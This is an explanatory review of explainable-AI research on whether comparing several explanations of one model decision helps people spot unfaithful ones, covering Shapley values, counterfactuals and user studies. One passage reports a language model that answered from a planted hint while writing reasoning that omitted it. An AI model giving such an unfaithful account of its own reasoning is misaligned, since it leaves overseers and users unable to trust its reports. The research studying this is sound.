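# Whether seeing several explanations of one AI decision helps people detect misleading explanations

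## What makes an explanation misleading, and what counts as detecting it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models whose workings nobody can read directly, and some laws entitle people to reasons for a decision about them. Some explanations list the inputs that mattered most, some describe a change that would have reversed the decision, and some are justifications written in prose by a language model. Any of these can misrepresent what the model did.

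One proposed safeguard is to show people several explanations of the same decision, in the hope that a bad one will stand out. No experiment seems to have tested this directly with different kinds of explanation whose accuracy the experimenters knew beforehand. Many experiments come close, but they use "misleading" and "detect" in several senses, and their results are hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

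### Four explanations of one refusal

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. An automated system turns her down, and the bank can explain the decision in several ways.

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to this decision. Her scores might be account balance −0.6, income +0.2 and age −0.1 (invented figures), where a minus sign means the feature pushed towards refusal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups attribution methods by how they compute the scores. Some delete or replace an input and record how far the output moves. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs similar to the case. SHAP averages how much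 a feature changes the output when it is added to different combinations of the other features. For an image, the scores appear as coloured regions over the picture, called a heat map or saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. For example, the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account. This form goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gives the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. That paper already suggested giving people several varied counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful.

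An example-based explanation consists of similar or typical cases and their outcomes, such as a 34-year-old with a $48,000 income and $3,500 in the bank who got a loan and defaulted. A written explanation is a reason in ordinary language, such as "Your savings are too low to cover the repayments if your income falls." Language models now usually write these.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote fictional refusals with four styles of explanation: input influence, the change needed for a different outcome, a similar past case, and statistics about the applicant's demographic group. In one experiment, 325 participants each saw a single style or no explanation, and differences between the scenarios masked any effect of style on how just they found the decisions. In another, 65 participants saw an applicant refused by four lenders or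 insurers, each using a different style, and style did affect their judgements. So comparing explanations can change people's judgement, at least of fairness. But the study deliberately didn't consider whether the explanations were true to a model, and each explained a different decision, so none could have shown that another was misleading.

### Faithful, plausible and factually correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the bank's model turned the applicant down because of her age. A letter about her low balance is then plausible but unfaithful, while an attribution that puts nearly all the weight on age is faithful, even if it looks odd to her. Jacovi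 and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states explicitly that a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model is right and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

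American credit law requires explanations to be faithful, though it doesn't use that word. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, requires that a lender's reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A letter that gave the applicant's balance as the reason when the model had based its decision on age would break that rule, even if the reason sounded sensible.

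*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays with AI advice, uses a further quality, factual correctness. An explanation is factually correct if its statements about the case are true, whether or not the model used them. The applicant does have only $4,000, and people with small balances may well default more often. If the model actually based its decision on her age, an explanation citing those two facts would be factually correct but would misrepresent how the model decided. Conversely, if the system had misread her balance as $400, a faithful explanation would report that false figure.

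The applicant can look up her balance but not what the model did with it. Jacovi and Goldberg went further and argued that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. This is probably too strong, though if it were true, there would be no need to test whether people can detect misleading explanations. Someone who has watched the model handle other cases, or who has a second explanation that contradicts the first, has some evidence about faithfulness without fully understanding the model. But the argument does show that researchers cannot find out which explanations are unfaithful by asking people which ones look wrong, because the answers would measure plausibility.

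Researchers can also plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave a small language model a multiple-choice problem, which it got wrong. When they added a hint at the right answer, the model produced a clean derivation of that answer and didn't mention the hint. The researchers had seen the answer change after they added the hint, so they had good reason to think that the derivation left out a cause, but someone reading only the derivation would see no sign of the omission.

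Automatic scores are a less reliable way to tell whether an explanation is faithful. One common score deletes reasoning steps one at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes, assuming that a faithful answer depends on its stated steps. When Angdembay and colleagues checked this score against human labels, it did worse than chance, correctly ranking a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning about 35% of the time. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as yes or no. Sorting explanations into "faithful" and "unfaithful" therefore requires a cutoff, and readers need to know where the experimenter set it.

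### Three ways to mislead

A misleading explanation leaves its reader with a false belief about the model or about whether its answer is right. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) apply it only to faults of the system, meaning a wrong prediction or an unfaithful explanation, and classify readers' faulty inferences separately. Kayser and colleagues use it only for a factually sound explanation of a wrong answer. The broad definition suits a question about detection because the reader has to notice or avoid the false belief.

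The clearest example of a misleading explanation is an unfaithful one. The applicant reads that her balance was too low, saves for years, and learns from the next refusal that the money made no difference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an idea of how common such explanations are when language models explain their own answers. Other models read each explanation and predicted how the first model would answer related questions. On average, the explanations made these predictions more accurate. But about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two very small models, led every predictor to the wrong prediction. Because the predictors were models, these figures don't measure how easily the same explanations would mislead people.

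An explanation can also mislead by making a wrong answer convincing. Even a faithful explanation can do this, because it can accurately describe how the model reached its mistake. In one of Kayser and colleagues' X-ray cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. Experts rated its explanations as largely correct, and the explanations led participants to agree with the AI. When people accept an AI's wrong answer, researchers call it over-reliance.

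*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) shows that text explanations can persuade people almost as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When given text explanations, those without experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a related tendency in small groups of 25. Participants judged more of the AI's answers to be correct when they saw reasoning or after-the-fact explanations, even though they earned money for each correct judgement.

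Misleading explanations are hardest to guard against when they are accurate but the reader infers too much from them. The applicant with the $14,000 target plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues identify the assumptions behind her plan. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000 (monotonicity), and that the advice will still hold when her other data change, including her age, which will be two years higher (stability). She may also assume that people much like her would get the same advice. If the model is complicated, all these assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is correct, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual which kind of model she is dealing with.

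Günther and colleagues' remedy is a card that states the scope of the explanation. Their example, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 DM and adds that this works only as long as he does not open a checking account. Hardly anyone would guess that condition. The CFPB's rules can leave applicants guessing in this way, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

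### Four things a study can measure

Researchers can ask people to identify the unfaithful explanation or the wrong answer. For wrong answers, they often record whether people accept or overrule the AI. They can also ask people to predict the model's output on an input, a task called forward simulation. The success rate on this task is called simulatability. Or they can ask people how much they trust the system.

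Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and grouped their measures under trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of human and AI. They have no separate category for detecting unfaithful explanations. The closest measure is the detection of undesired behaviour, such as reliance on a biased feature, in which people use explanations to find faults in the model rather than in the explanation itself. They also report that how well people think they understand a model often doesn't match how well they do when tested, which is a reason to put little weight on questionnaires alone.

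People who do well on one of these measures may not do well on another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that claims to mark the words a model relied on, but actually picks them at random: content words when the model is right, and punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept right answers and doubt wrong ones. Their performance improves, even though every explanation is unfaithful and they have not detected any of them as such.

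Real data show a milder version. Angdembay and colleagues worked with 1,303 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by four language models, which human annotators had labelled for faithfulness:

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

A reader who recognised every wrong answer and treated the reasoning behind it as unfaithful would catch 233 of the 340 unfaithful pieces of reasoning, about 69%, and wrongly flag 281 of the 963 faithful ones. She would miss the other 107 because they are unfaithful reasoning behind right answers, which checking answers cannot reveal. The proportions come from models that are now old, and the labels come from people, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to them. Still, detecting wrong answers could replace detecting unfaithful reasoning only if the two overlapped almost perfectly,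 and here they are far from doing so.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

A reader who flags every explanation as unfaithful will catch all the unfaithful ones. Any useful measure has to count the cost of that, and signal-detection theory offers a standard way, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies to the explanations in recommender systems. When the target is unfaithfulness, the hit rate is the share of unfaithful explanations that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful explanations that they flag too. The sensitivity, d' (read "d prime"), combines them:

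d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each explanation gives the reader some amount of evidence that something is wrong. These amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for faithful and one for unfaithful explanations, and d' is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. At d' = 0, the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart. The reader flags an explanation when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual measure of this threshold, the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A high c means the reader needs strong evidence before flagging an explanation.

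A hypothetical experiment uses 40 unfaithful and 40 faithful explanations. One group of readers sees a single explanation of each decision, and another group sees two.

| Readers see | Unfaithful flagged | Faithful flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Two explanations | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

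d' is about 0.76 for the first group (−0.52 − (−1.28)) and about 0.52 for the second (0 − (−0.52)). The second group catches eight more unfaithful explanations but also flags eight more faithful ones, so counting only hits would wrongly suggest that the extra explanation helped. If the first group had simply lowered its threshold until it flagged 12 faithful explanations, it would have caught about 24 unfaithful ones, compared with the second group's 20. The second explanation has made readers more suspicious and somewhat worse at telling unfaithful explanations from faithful ones.

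That conclusion depends on the bell-curve assumption behind d'. The two groups are equally accurate, each with 48 correct judgements out of 80. With counts this small, chance could also easily produce the gap in d' (the gap's standard error is roughly 0.45), so a real experiment would need far more judgements.

The same calculation can measure how well people detect wrong answers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice after initially disagreeing with the AI, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. By these definitions, the switching rates in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* give a d' of about 0.11 for people without AI experience who saw text explanations. People with experience switched in 51.1% of cases where the AI was right and 36.9% where it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 0.36. They accepted correct advice less often than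 people without experience, but were better at telling it from incorrect advice. Neither figure measures whether anyone noticed an unfaithful explanation.

To test whether several explanations help, an experimenter has to show two groups the same decisions, each with the same explanation to judge, and show only one group further explanations of those decisions. She knows which of the explanations being judged are misleading because she built them that way or planted the cause of the decision. If she gives one group a counterfactual and the other an attribution with an example, the groups are judging different explanations as well as seeing different numbers of them, and either could produce a difference in their results. Some of the explanations being judged also have to be sound. Otherwise there are no false alarms to count, and a reader who distrusts everything gets a perfect score.

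## When two explanations of one decision contradict each other

Two explanations of the same decision that seem to contradict each other are often both accurate, because different kinds of explanation answer different questions about a model. A reader who takes them as answers to the same question may wrongly conclude that one is false.

### Accurate explanations that look contradictory

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has an income of at least $50,000 or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. The model approves an applicant who has an income of $60,000 and a guarantor. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

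The simplest kind of attribution removes one feature and records how far the output falls. The model needs a value for every feature, so removing one means replacing it with the value of a reference applicant, called the baseline. Here the baseline has an income of 30 and no guarantor. The model still approves the applicant if her income drops to 30, because she has a guarantor, or if she loses the guarantor, because her income is 60. Neither removal changes the output, so both features get a score of 0.

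SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are computed by starting from the baseline and adding the applicant's own features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. The baseline applicant gets 0. Adding either income or the guarantor first raises the output to 1, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

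*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists two properties that lead to the same scores without any averaging. Under "efficiency", the scores must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, which is 1. Under "symmetry", features with interchangeable roles must get equal scores. The rule depends only on whether income reaches 50 and whether there is a guarantor, and these two conditions are interchangeable, so each feature gets a score of 0.5.

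A counterfactual has to turn the approval into a refusal. Here that means both lowering her income to 49 and removing her guarantor, because her current income or the guarantor alone is enough for approval.

The applicant could therefore read that neither feature made a difference, that both contributed equally, and that the lender would have refused her only if she had lacked both. All three statements are correct, and together they tell her more than any one of the explanations could, as a comparison with a stricter model shows. If the model required both an income of 50 and a guarantor, it would give these results.

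| | Either feature is enough | The model requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Score from removing income | 0 | 1 |
| Score from removing the guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest counterfactual | Change both features | Change either feature |

The Shapley values are identical because, under the stricter rule, the first feature to join adds nothing and the last adds 1. Someone who saw only these values couldn't tell which rule the model follows. The removal scores and the counterfactual distinguish the two rules.

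### Necessary features and sufficient features

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe these differences. A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it alone would change the decision. It is sufficient if keeping it the same guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. The applicant's income is sufficient but not necessary if either feature alone is enough for approval, and necessary but not sufficient if the model requires both.

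Few features of a realistic model are perfectly necessary or sufficient, so they measure both properties as fractions:

- α is the fraction of alternative values for a feature that would change the decision while everything else stays the same.
- β is the fraction of alternative values for the other features that would leave the decision unchanged while this feature stays the same.

For the applicant under the more generous rule, α is 0 and β is 1 for each feature. Both fractions depend on which alternative values the researcher allows.

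Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, while attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP tend to identify sufficient ones. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, for an input where x₁ and x₂ both equal 1. An attribution gives x₁ much more importance because its weight is larger. But the total is only 0.55, so reducing either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 reverses the decision. Shapley values are only loosely linked to sufficiency, though. In the loan example, they are the same whether each feature is sufficient on its own or neither is.

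To test whether highly ranked features were necessary or sufficient in practice, Mothilal and colleagues took 200 cases from each of three public datasets on income and credit. They let a search for counterfactuals change only one of the top three features and counted how often this reversed the decision. On German credit data with 20 features, changing any one of the top three reversed the decision in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Searches that could change any feature except the top three nearly always reversed it, but they could change 17 features instead of one.

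The researchers then held one top feature fixed and let the search change everything else. On the German data and a census dataset, the search still reversed the decision almost every time, so the measured sufficiency was close to zero. This test is demanding when 19 other features are free to change, and failing it doesn't make an attribution wrong. But given this result, readers shouldn't assume that changing the "most important feature" would reverse the decision, or that keeping it would preserve the decision.

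They also examined a model that used 222 features to predict whether a hospital would admit an emergency patient. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity score that a nurse had assigned on arrival. Someone who relied on LIME alone would also have thought the model depended mainly on patients' complaints, and might have judged it fair. But the counterfactuals showed that changing demographic features, which included race and religion, could also alter predictions. They showed that judging the model fair was risky, without proving LIME's explanation false. No people took part, so this doesn't show that a reader would have noticed the problem.

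Researchers also define necessity in more than one way. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes probabilistic definitions, where a feature's sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given the feature, and its necessity is the probability of the feature given the outcome. Suppose the lender approves 60 people, 15 of whom have guarantors, and refuses nobody who has one. Having a guarantor then has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 15/60, or 0.25. For the applicant with an income of 60, Mothilal and colleagues' measure would put the guarantor's necessity at 0. Two reports could therefore give different figures for "necessity" and both be correct.

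### Contradictions that a query can settle

Some explanations really do contradict each other. Suppose a lender writes to a rejected applicant that his postcode played no part in the decision, but a counterfactual explanation shows that he would have been approved with a different postcode. If "played no part" means that the decision didn't depend on the postcode, the two explanations cannot both be true.

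Anyone who can run the model can find out which explanation is false by entering the applicant's data with only the postcode changed to the other one. If the model approves him, the counterfactual is correct and the letter is false. One query is enough because the counterfactual is a claim about the model's output on one input, though a model with a random element would need several runs. If the model refuses him again, the counterfactual is false, but the letter may be false too, since some other postcode might have led to an approval. The applicant usually can't run the model, so he would need the lender or an auditor to do it.

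An attribution score is harder to check because it summarises the model's outputs on many inputs, and the choice of inputs depends on the method and the baseline. Different scores for the same decision can therefore all be correct. In the guarantor example, the scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for any baseline applicant whom the model would refuse. If the baseline applicant has an income of 55 and no guarantor, the model approves them too, so there is no difference in output to divide and both Shapley values are 0. If the lender instead averages over a group of reference applicants, 40% of whom the model would refuse, each feature scores 0.2.

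Even a score of zero for postcode wouldn't contradict the counterfactual. If the baseline applicant lives in the same postcode as the real one, swapping their postcodes changes nothing, and the Shapley value is zero however the model treats other postcodes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a related example of a linear model in which being male scores 0 or −10 against a baseline of all zeros, depending on how gender is encoded. So if a lender reports a zero score as "your postcode played no part", that explanation can be false even though the score is correct.

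Methods that fill in a missing feature using data from similar people can produce the opposite mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all of the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Because x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing either value is enough to predict the output, so the method splits the difference of 22.5 equally and gives 11.25 to x, even though the model never uses it. An auditor relying on such a score could wrongly accuse a lender of using postcodes.

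These choices also matter outside constructed examples. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares the Shapley values of a single input under several reasonable baselines and calls the baselines "far from interchangeable". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they represent an absent feature. The study's 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version made the analysts more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations made them more confident. Each review showed at most one version, so the analysts could not see whether another version would have ranked the features differently.

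Someone who knows the method and the baseline can recompute a score, but an exact Shapley calculation with 20 features involves more than a million combinations of present and absent features. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of these combinations, which is another reason two correct-looking attributions can differ.

### How much a disagreement reveals

Usually a reader can't run the model and has only the disagreement as evidence. To calculate from it how likely an explanation is to be unfaithful, the reader can use Bayes' rule, but needs to know how common unfaithful explanations are, how often a second explanation disagrees with an unfaithful one, and how often it disagrees with a faithful one.

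Suppose that 20% of explanations are unfaithful, and that a second explanation disagrees with 80% of the unfaithful ones and 60% of the faithful ones. These rates are invented. When a disagreement occurs, the probability that the explanation in question is unfaithful is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%.

The disagreement has raised the reader's suspicion only from 20% to 25%. If faithful explanations met with disagreement just 10% of the time, suspicion would rise to 67%. The table shows both cases for 100 explanations.

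| | Faithful ones meet disagreement 60% of the time | Faithful ones meet disagreement 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, with disagreement | 16 | 16 |
| Faithful, with disagreement | 48 | 8 |
| Unfaithful, with agreement | 4 | 4 |
| Faithful, with agreement | 32 | 72 |
| Chance of unfaithfulness after disagreement | 25% | 67% |
| Chance of unfaithfulness after agreement | 11% | 5% |

A reader who flags an explanation whenever a second one disagrees with it catches 16 of the 20 unfaithful explanations in both columns. But her false-alarm rate is 60% in the first column, which gives a d' of about 0.59, and 10% in the second, which gives a d' of about 2.12.

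Readers who see explanations of different kinds are probably closer to the first column, at least if they treat every apparent contradiction as real. Attribution methods can also differ widely from one another. In Mothilal and colleagues' hospital data, LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation. A reader who knew what each method measured would do better. Suppose 40 of the 48 disagreements with faithful explanations are only apparent, like the one between scores of 0 and 0.5 for the guarantor. If she recognises and ignores all 40 but still notices the 16 disagreements with unfaithful explanations, she moves from the first column to the second without seeing more explanations.

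Agreement between explanations should reassure a reader only if a second explanation disagrees more often with unfaithful explanations than with faithful ones. This can fail when someone falsifies several explanations together. If a second explanation disagreed with only 30% of the unfaithful explanations but still with 60% of the faithful ones, agreement would raise the probability that an explanation is unfaithful from 20% to about 30%. A reader who didn't know about the falsification would mistake the agreement for evidence of faithfulness.

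### What people read into accurate explanations

A reader's ability to set aside apparent contradictions depends on knowing what an explanation leaves open. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used logistic regression and decision trees, two simple kinds of model whose workings they could inspect directly, so they could be sure that all the explanations were faithful and that any false belief came from participants misreading them.

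Each participant saw four explanations of predictions about disease risk:

- a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changed as two features varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree

Every explanation came with two statements. One could be marked true or false from the explanation. The explanation didn't give enough information to judge the other, so the right answer for that one was "cannot infer". For example, the map covered only two of the seven features, so it could not show whether those two were the most influential.

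Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did worse on statements that the explanation couldn't settle, where the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four.

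People understood the map and the chart best, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them than from the counterfactual. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The statements differed between explanation types, so some may have been harder than others. But the general tendency to read too much into an explanation would produce the false contradictions described above. A person who thinks a counterfactual lists the most important features will see a conflict when an attribution ranks other features higher.

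Each explanation in this experiment concerned a different disease and person, so nobody could compare two explanations of one prediction. The researchers suggested that letting people compare explanations that cover each other's gaps might help.

### Complementary pairs and the need for overlap

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) turns this suggestion into a method for choosing pairs of explanations. A designer first lists what an explanation states and what readers are likely to infer from it without justification, then looks for a second explanation that supplies the missing information. The second explanation should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without much repetition, and share enough context with the first for readers to connect the two.

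Three quantities describe a pair. Information richness, H(X), is the amount of understandable information in explanation X. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount that X and Y share. Information gain is what Y adds for someone who already has X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

If a counterfactual contained 5 hypothetical units of information and shared 2 with an attribution, it would add 3. The paper suggests that length or the number of features could indicate how rich an explanation is, but it gives no procedure for measuring how much two explanations share. Its symbols come from information theory, but here they illustrate the overlap more than they quantify it.

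The paper's example is a prediction of a patient's heart-attack risk. An attribution gives cholesterol the highest score, followed by blood pressure and exercise. The patient might infer that lowering her cholesterol alone would change the prediction. A counterfactual shows that a smaller change, lower blood pressure combined with more exercise, would be enough. If she saw only the counterfactual, she might think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, and the attribution corrects that impression. The example is plausible, but the paper contains no user study, and its authors leave to future work whether such pairs prevent misunderstandings.

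A pair of explanations that prevents misreading may still be useless for exposing a false explanation. If the attribution gives cholesterol a high score but the model ignores cholesterol completely, the counterfactual about blood pressure and exercise can still be correct, and it doesn't conflict with that score. The patient has no more reason to doubt the attribution than she had before. By Bayes' rule, because disagreement is equally likely whether or not the attribution is faithful, a 20% suspicion that it is false stays at 20%.

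Two explanations can contradict each other only if they make claims about the same thing. The paper advises against pairing counterfactuals with decision rules, which state the conditions that lead to each outcome, because they largely repeat each other. That repetition wastes the time of a reader who trusts both explanations, but it lets a suspicious reader check one against the other. Suppose a rule states that the model rates everyone with blood pressure above 140 as high risk, while a counterfactual states that the model would rate a patient with blood pressure of 150 as low risk if she exercised more. At least one of these explanations is false, and running the model on the patient's changed data would show whether the counterfactual is.

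Two explanations meant to help readers detect a misleading one need claims that overlap and methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. The framework asks for a little overlap so that readers can fit the explanations together, but that isn't enough for detection. The heart-attack explanations share a patient, a prediction and a set of features, and a false score for cholesterol can still go unnoticed. Overlapping claims aren't enough on their own either. If a program derives both the rule and the counterfactual from the same faulty approximation of the model, they will probably repeat the same error.

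### Adding explanations after a misreading

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants examined three explanations of one applicant's score: an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how the model's output for one person would change as one feature varies.

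Participants viewed each explanation alone and answered questions about which features mattered most, what effect they had, and what the applicant could change. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all of these questions. Seven of the nine participants assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine inferred importance from the shape or size of the ICE curves, although a curve doesn't measure how much a feature contributed to the current score.

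The researchers then displayed all three explanations side by side. Together these contained the answer to every question, but people did not reliably correct their earlier mistakes. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves and took an attribution that seemed to agree as confirmation of that reading. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying another suitable explanation didn't reliably correct misreadings either. Nine participants are too few to show how common these reactions are, but the interviews show that a false belief can persist whether accurate explanations seem to agree or disagree.

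The researchers concluded that people also needed to be told why the first explanation couldn't answer their question. They built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that states this limit before offering a second explanation. In an online experiment, 316 people saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group received the explanation with a short description, another could question a chatbot that only pointed out limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

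| Correct "cannot tell" responses | Explanation only | Chatbot points out limits | Chatbot points out limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People's accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanation could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions with the full Navigator. If the gains had come simply from choosing "cannot tell" more often, accuracy on these questions would have fallen. People had become better at distinguishing what the explanation showed from what it didn't.

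Some of the improvement over the first group may come from extra time and practice, since the chatbot groups took about 16 minutes on average and the first group about 10. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, so the further gains of 16 and 26 percentage points are better evidence that a second explanation helps once people know the limits of the first. The claim that extra explanations alone are not enough still depends on the nine interviews, because no group in the online experiment received a second explanation without a statement of limits. The final questions tested how well people understood a single type of explanation. Participants learned to recognise the limits of an explanation, but the experiment didn't test whether they could detect a deliberately false one, because all the explanations came from standard tools and none was deliberately false.

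## Explanations judged alone and judged side by side

Several researchers have deliberately corrupted explanations to test whether people treat them differently from sound ones. People who see only one explanation at a time usually treat both kinds much the same. Comparing explanations seems to change people's preferences, but in the experiments that found this, people rarely compared two explanations of the same decision.

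### Spoiled explanations seen alone

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some groups also saw a neural network's guess, and three of those groups saw a heat map with it. One group got the network's own maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes, the lines on the face and the mouth. Another got maps from a different network, trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. These maps often highlighted the wall behind the person. The third got fake maps made of random patches near the edge of the picture. The guesses always came from the same good network, so the background maps and the random patches misrepresented how it had reached them.

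| Participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the other network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random patches | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The differences in error between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. Chu and colleagues also measured trust, as the distance between a participant's guess and the network's, and again found no significant differences. Each group had about 83 people, who made ten guesses each. This was enough to detect a difference of one year in most cases, but not a much smaller one.

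At least one participant noticed the bad maps. After seeing random patches, this person wrote that the network "did a poor job recognizing face or features", but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded mostly right. This was sensible, since the network was about as accurate as people are. Trust in a prediction is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has detected a bad explanation. The ratings come closer to measuring detection, although the question combined how easy the explanations were to understand with how reasonable they seemed. Even the random patches scored above the middle of the scale.

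In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) found one situation in which bad explanations reduced trust. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The classifier gave no explanation, highlighted the four words it had relied on, or highlighted four random words. Of 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers, about 32 in each of the nine groups.

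The researchers checked the highlights by cutting each tweet down to its four highlighted words and running the classifier again. It gave the same label at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and about three-quarters of the time with random ones, so the random highlights were poor explanations but still carried some information about the classifier's decision. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

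| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Explanations made of random words lowered trust compared with faithful explanations only when the classifier was right 76% of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the classifier's three or four visible mistakes made people pay more attention. If so, people examine an explanation when they already have a reason to doubt the system, and they will probably miss a single bad explanation from a system that seems to work well.

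But the 76% classifier was also a simpler type of model, and its random highlights were slightly worse. In the tweets that participants saw, those highlights reproduced the classifier's label 64% of the time, compared with 74% for the other two classifiers. Some of the drop in trust may therefore come from worse explanations rather than greater attention.

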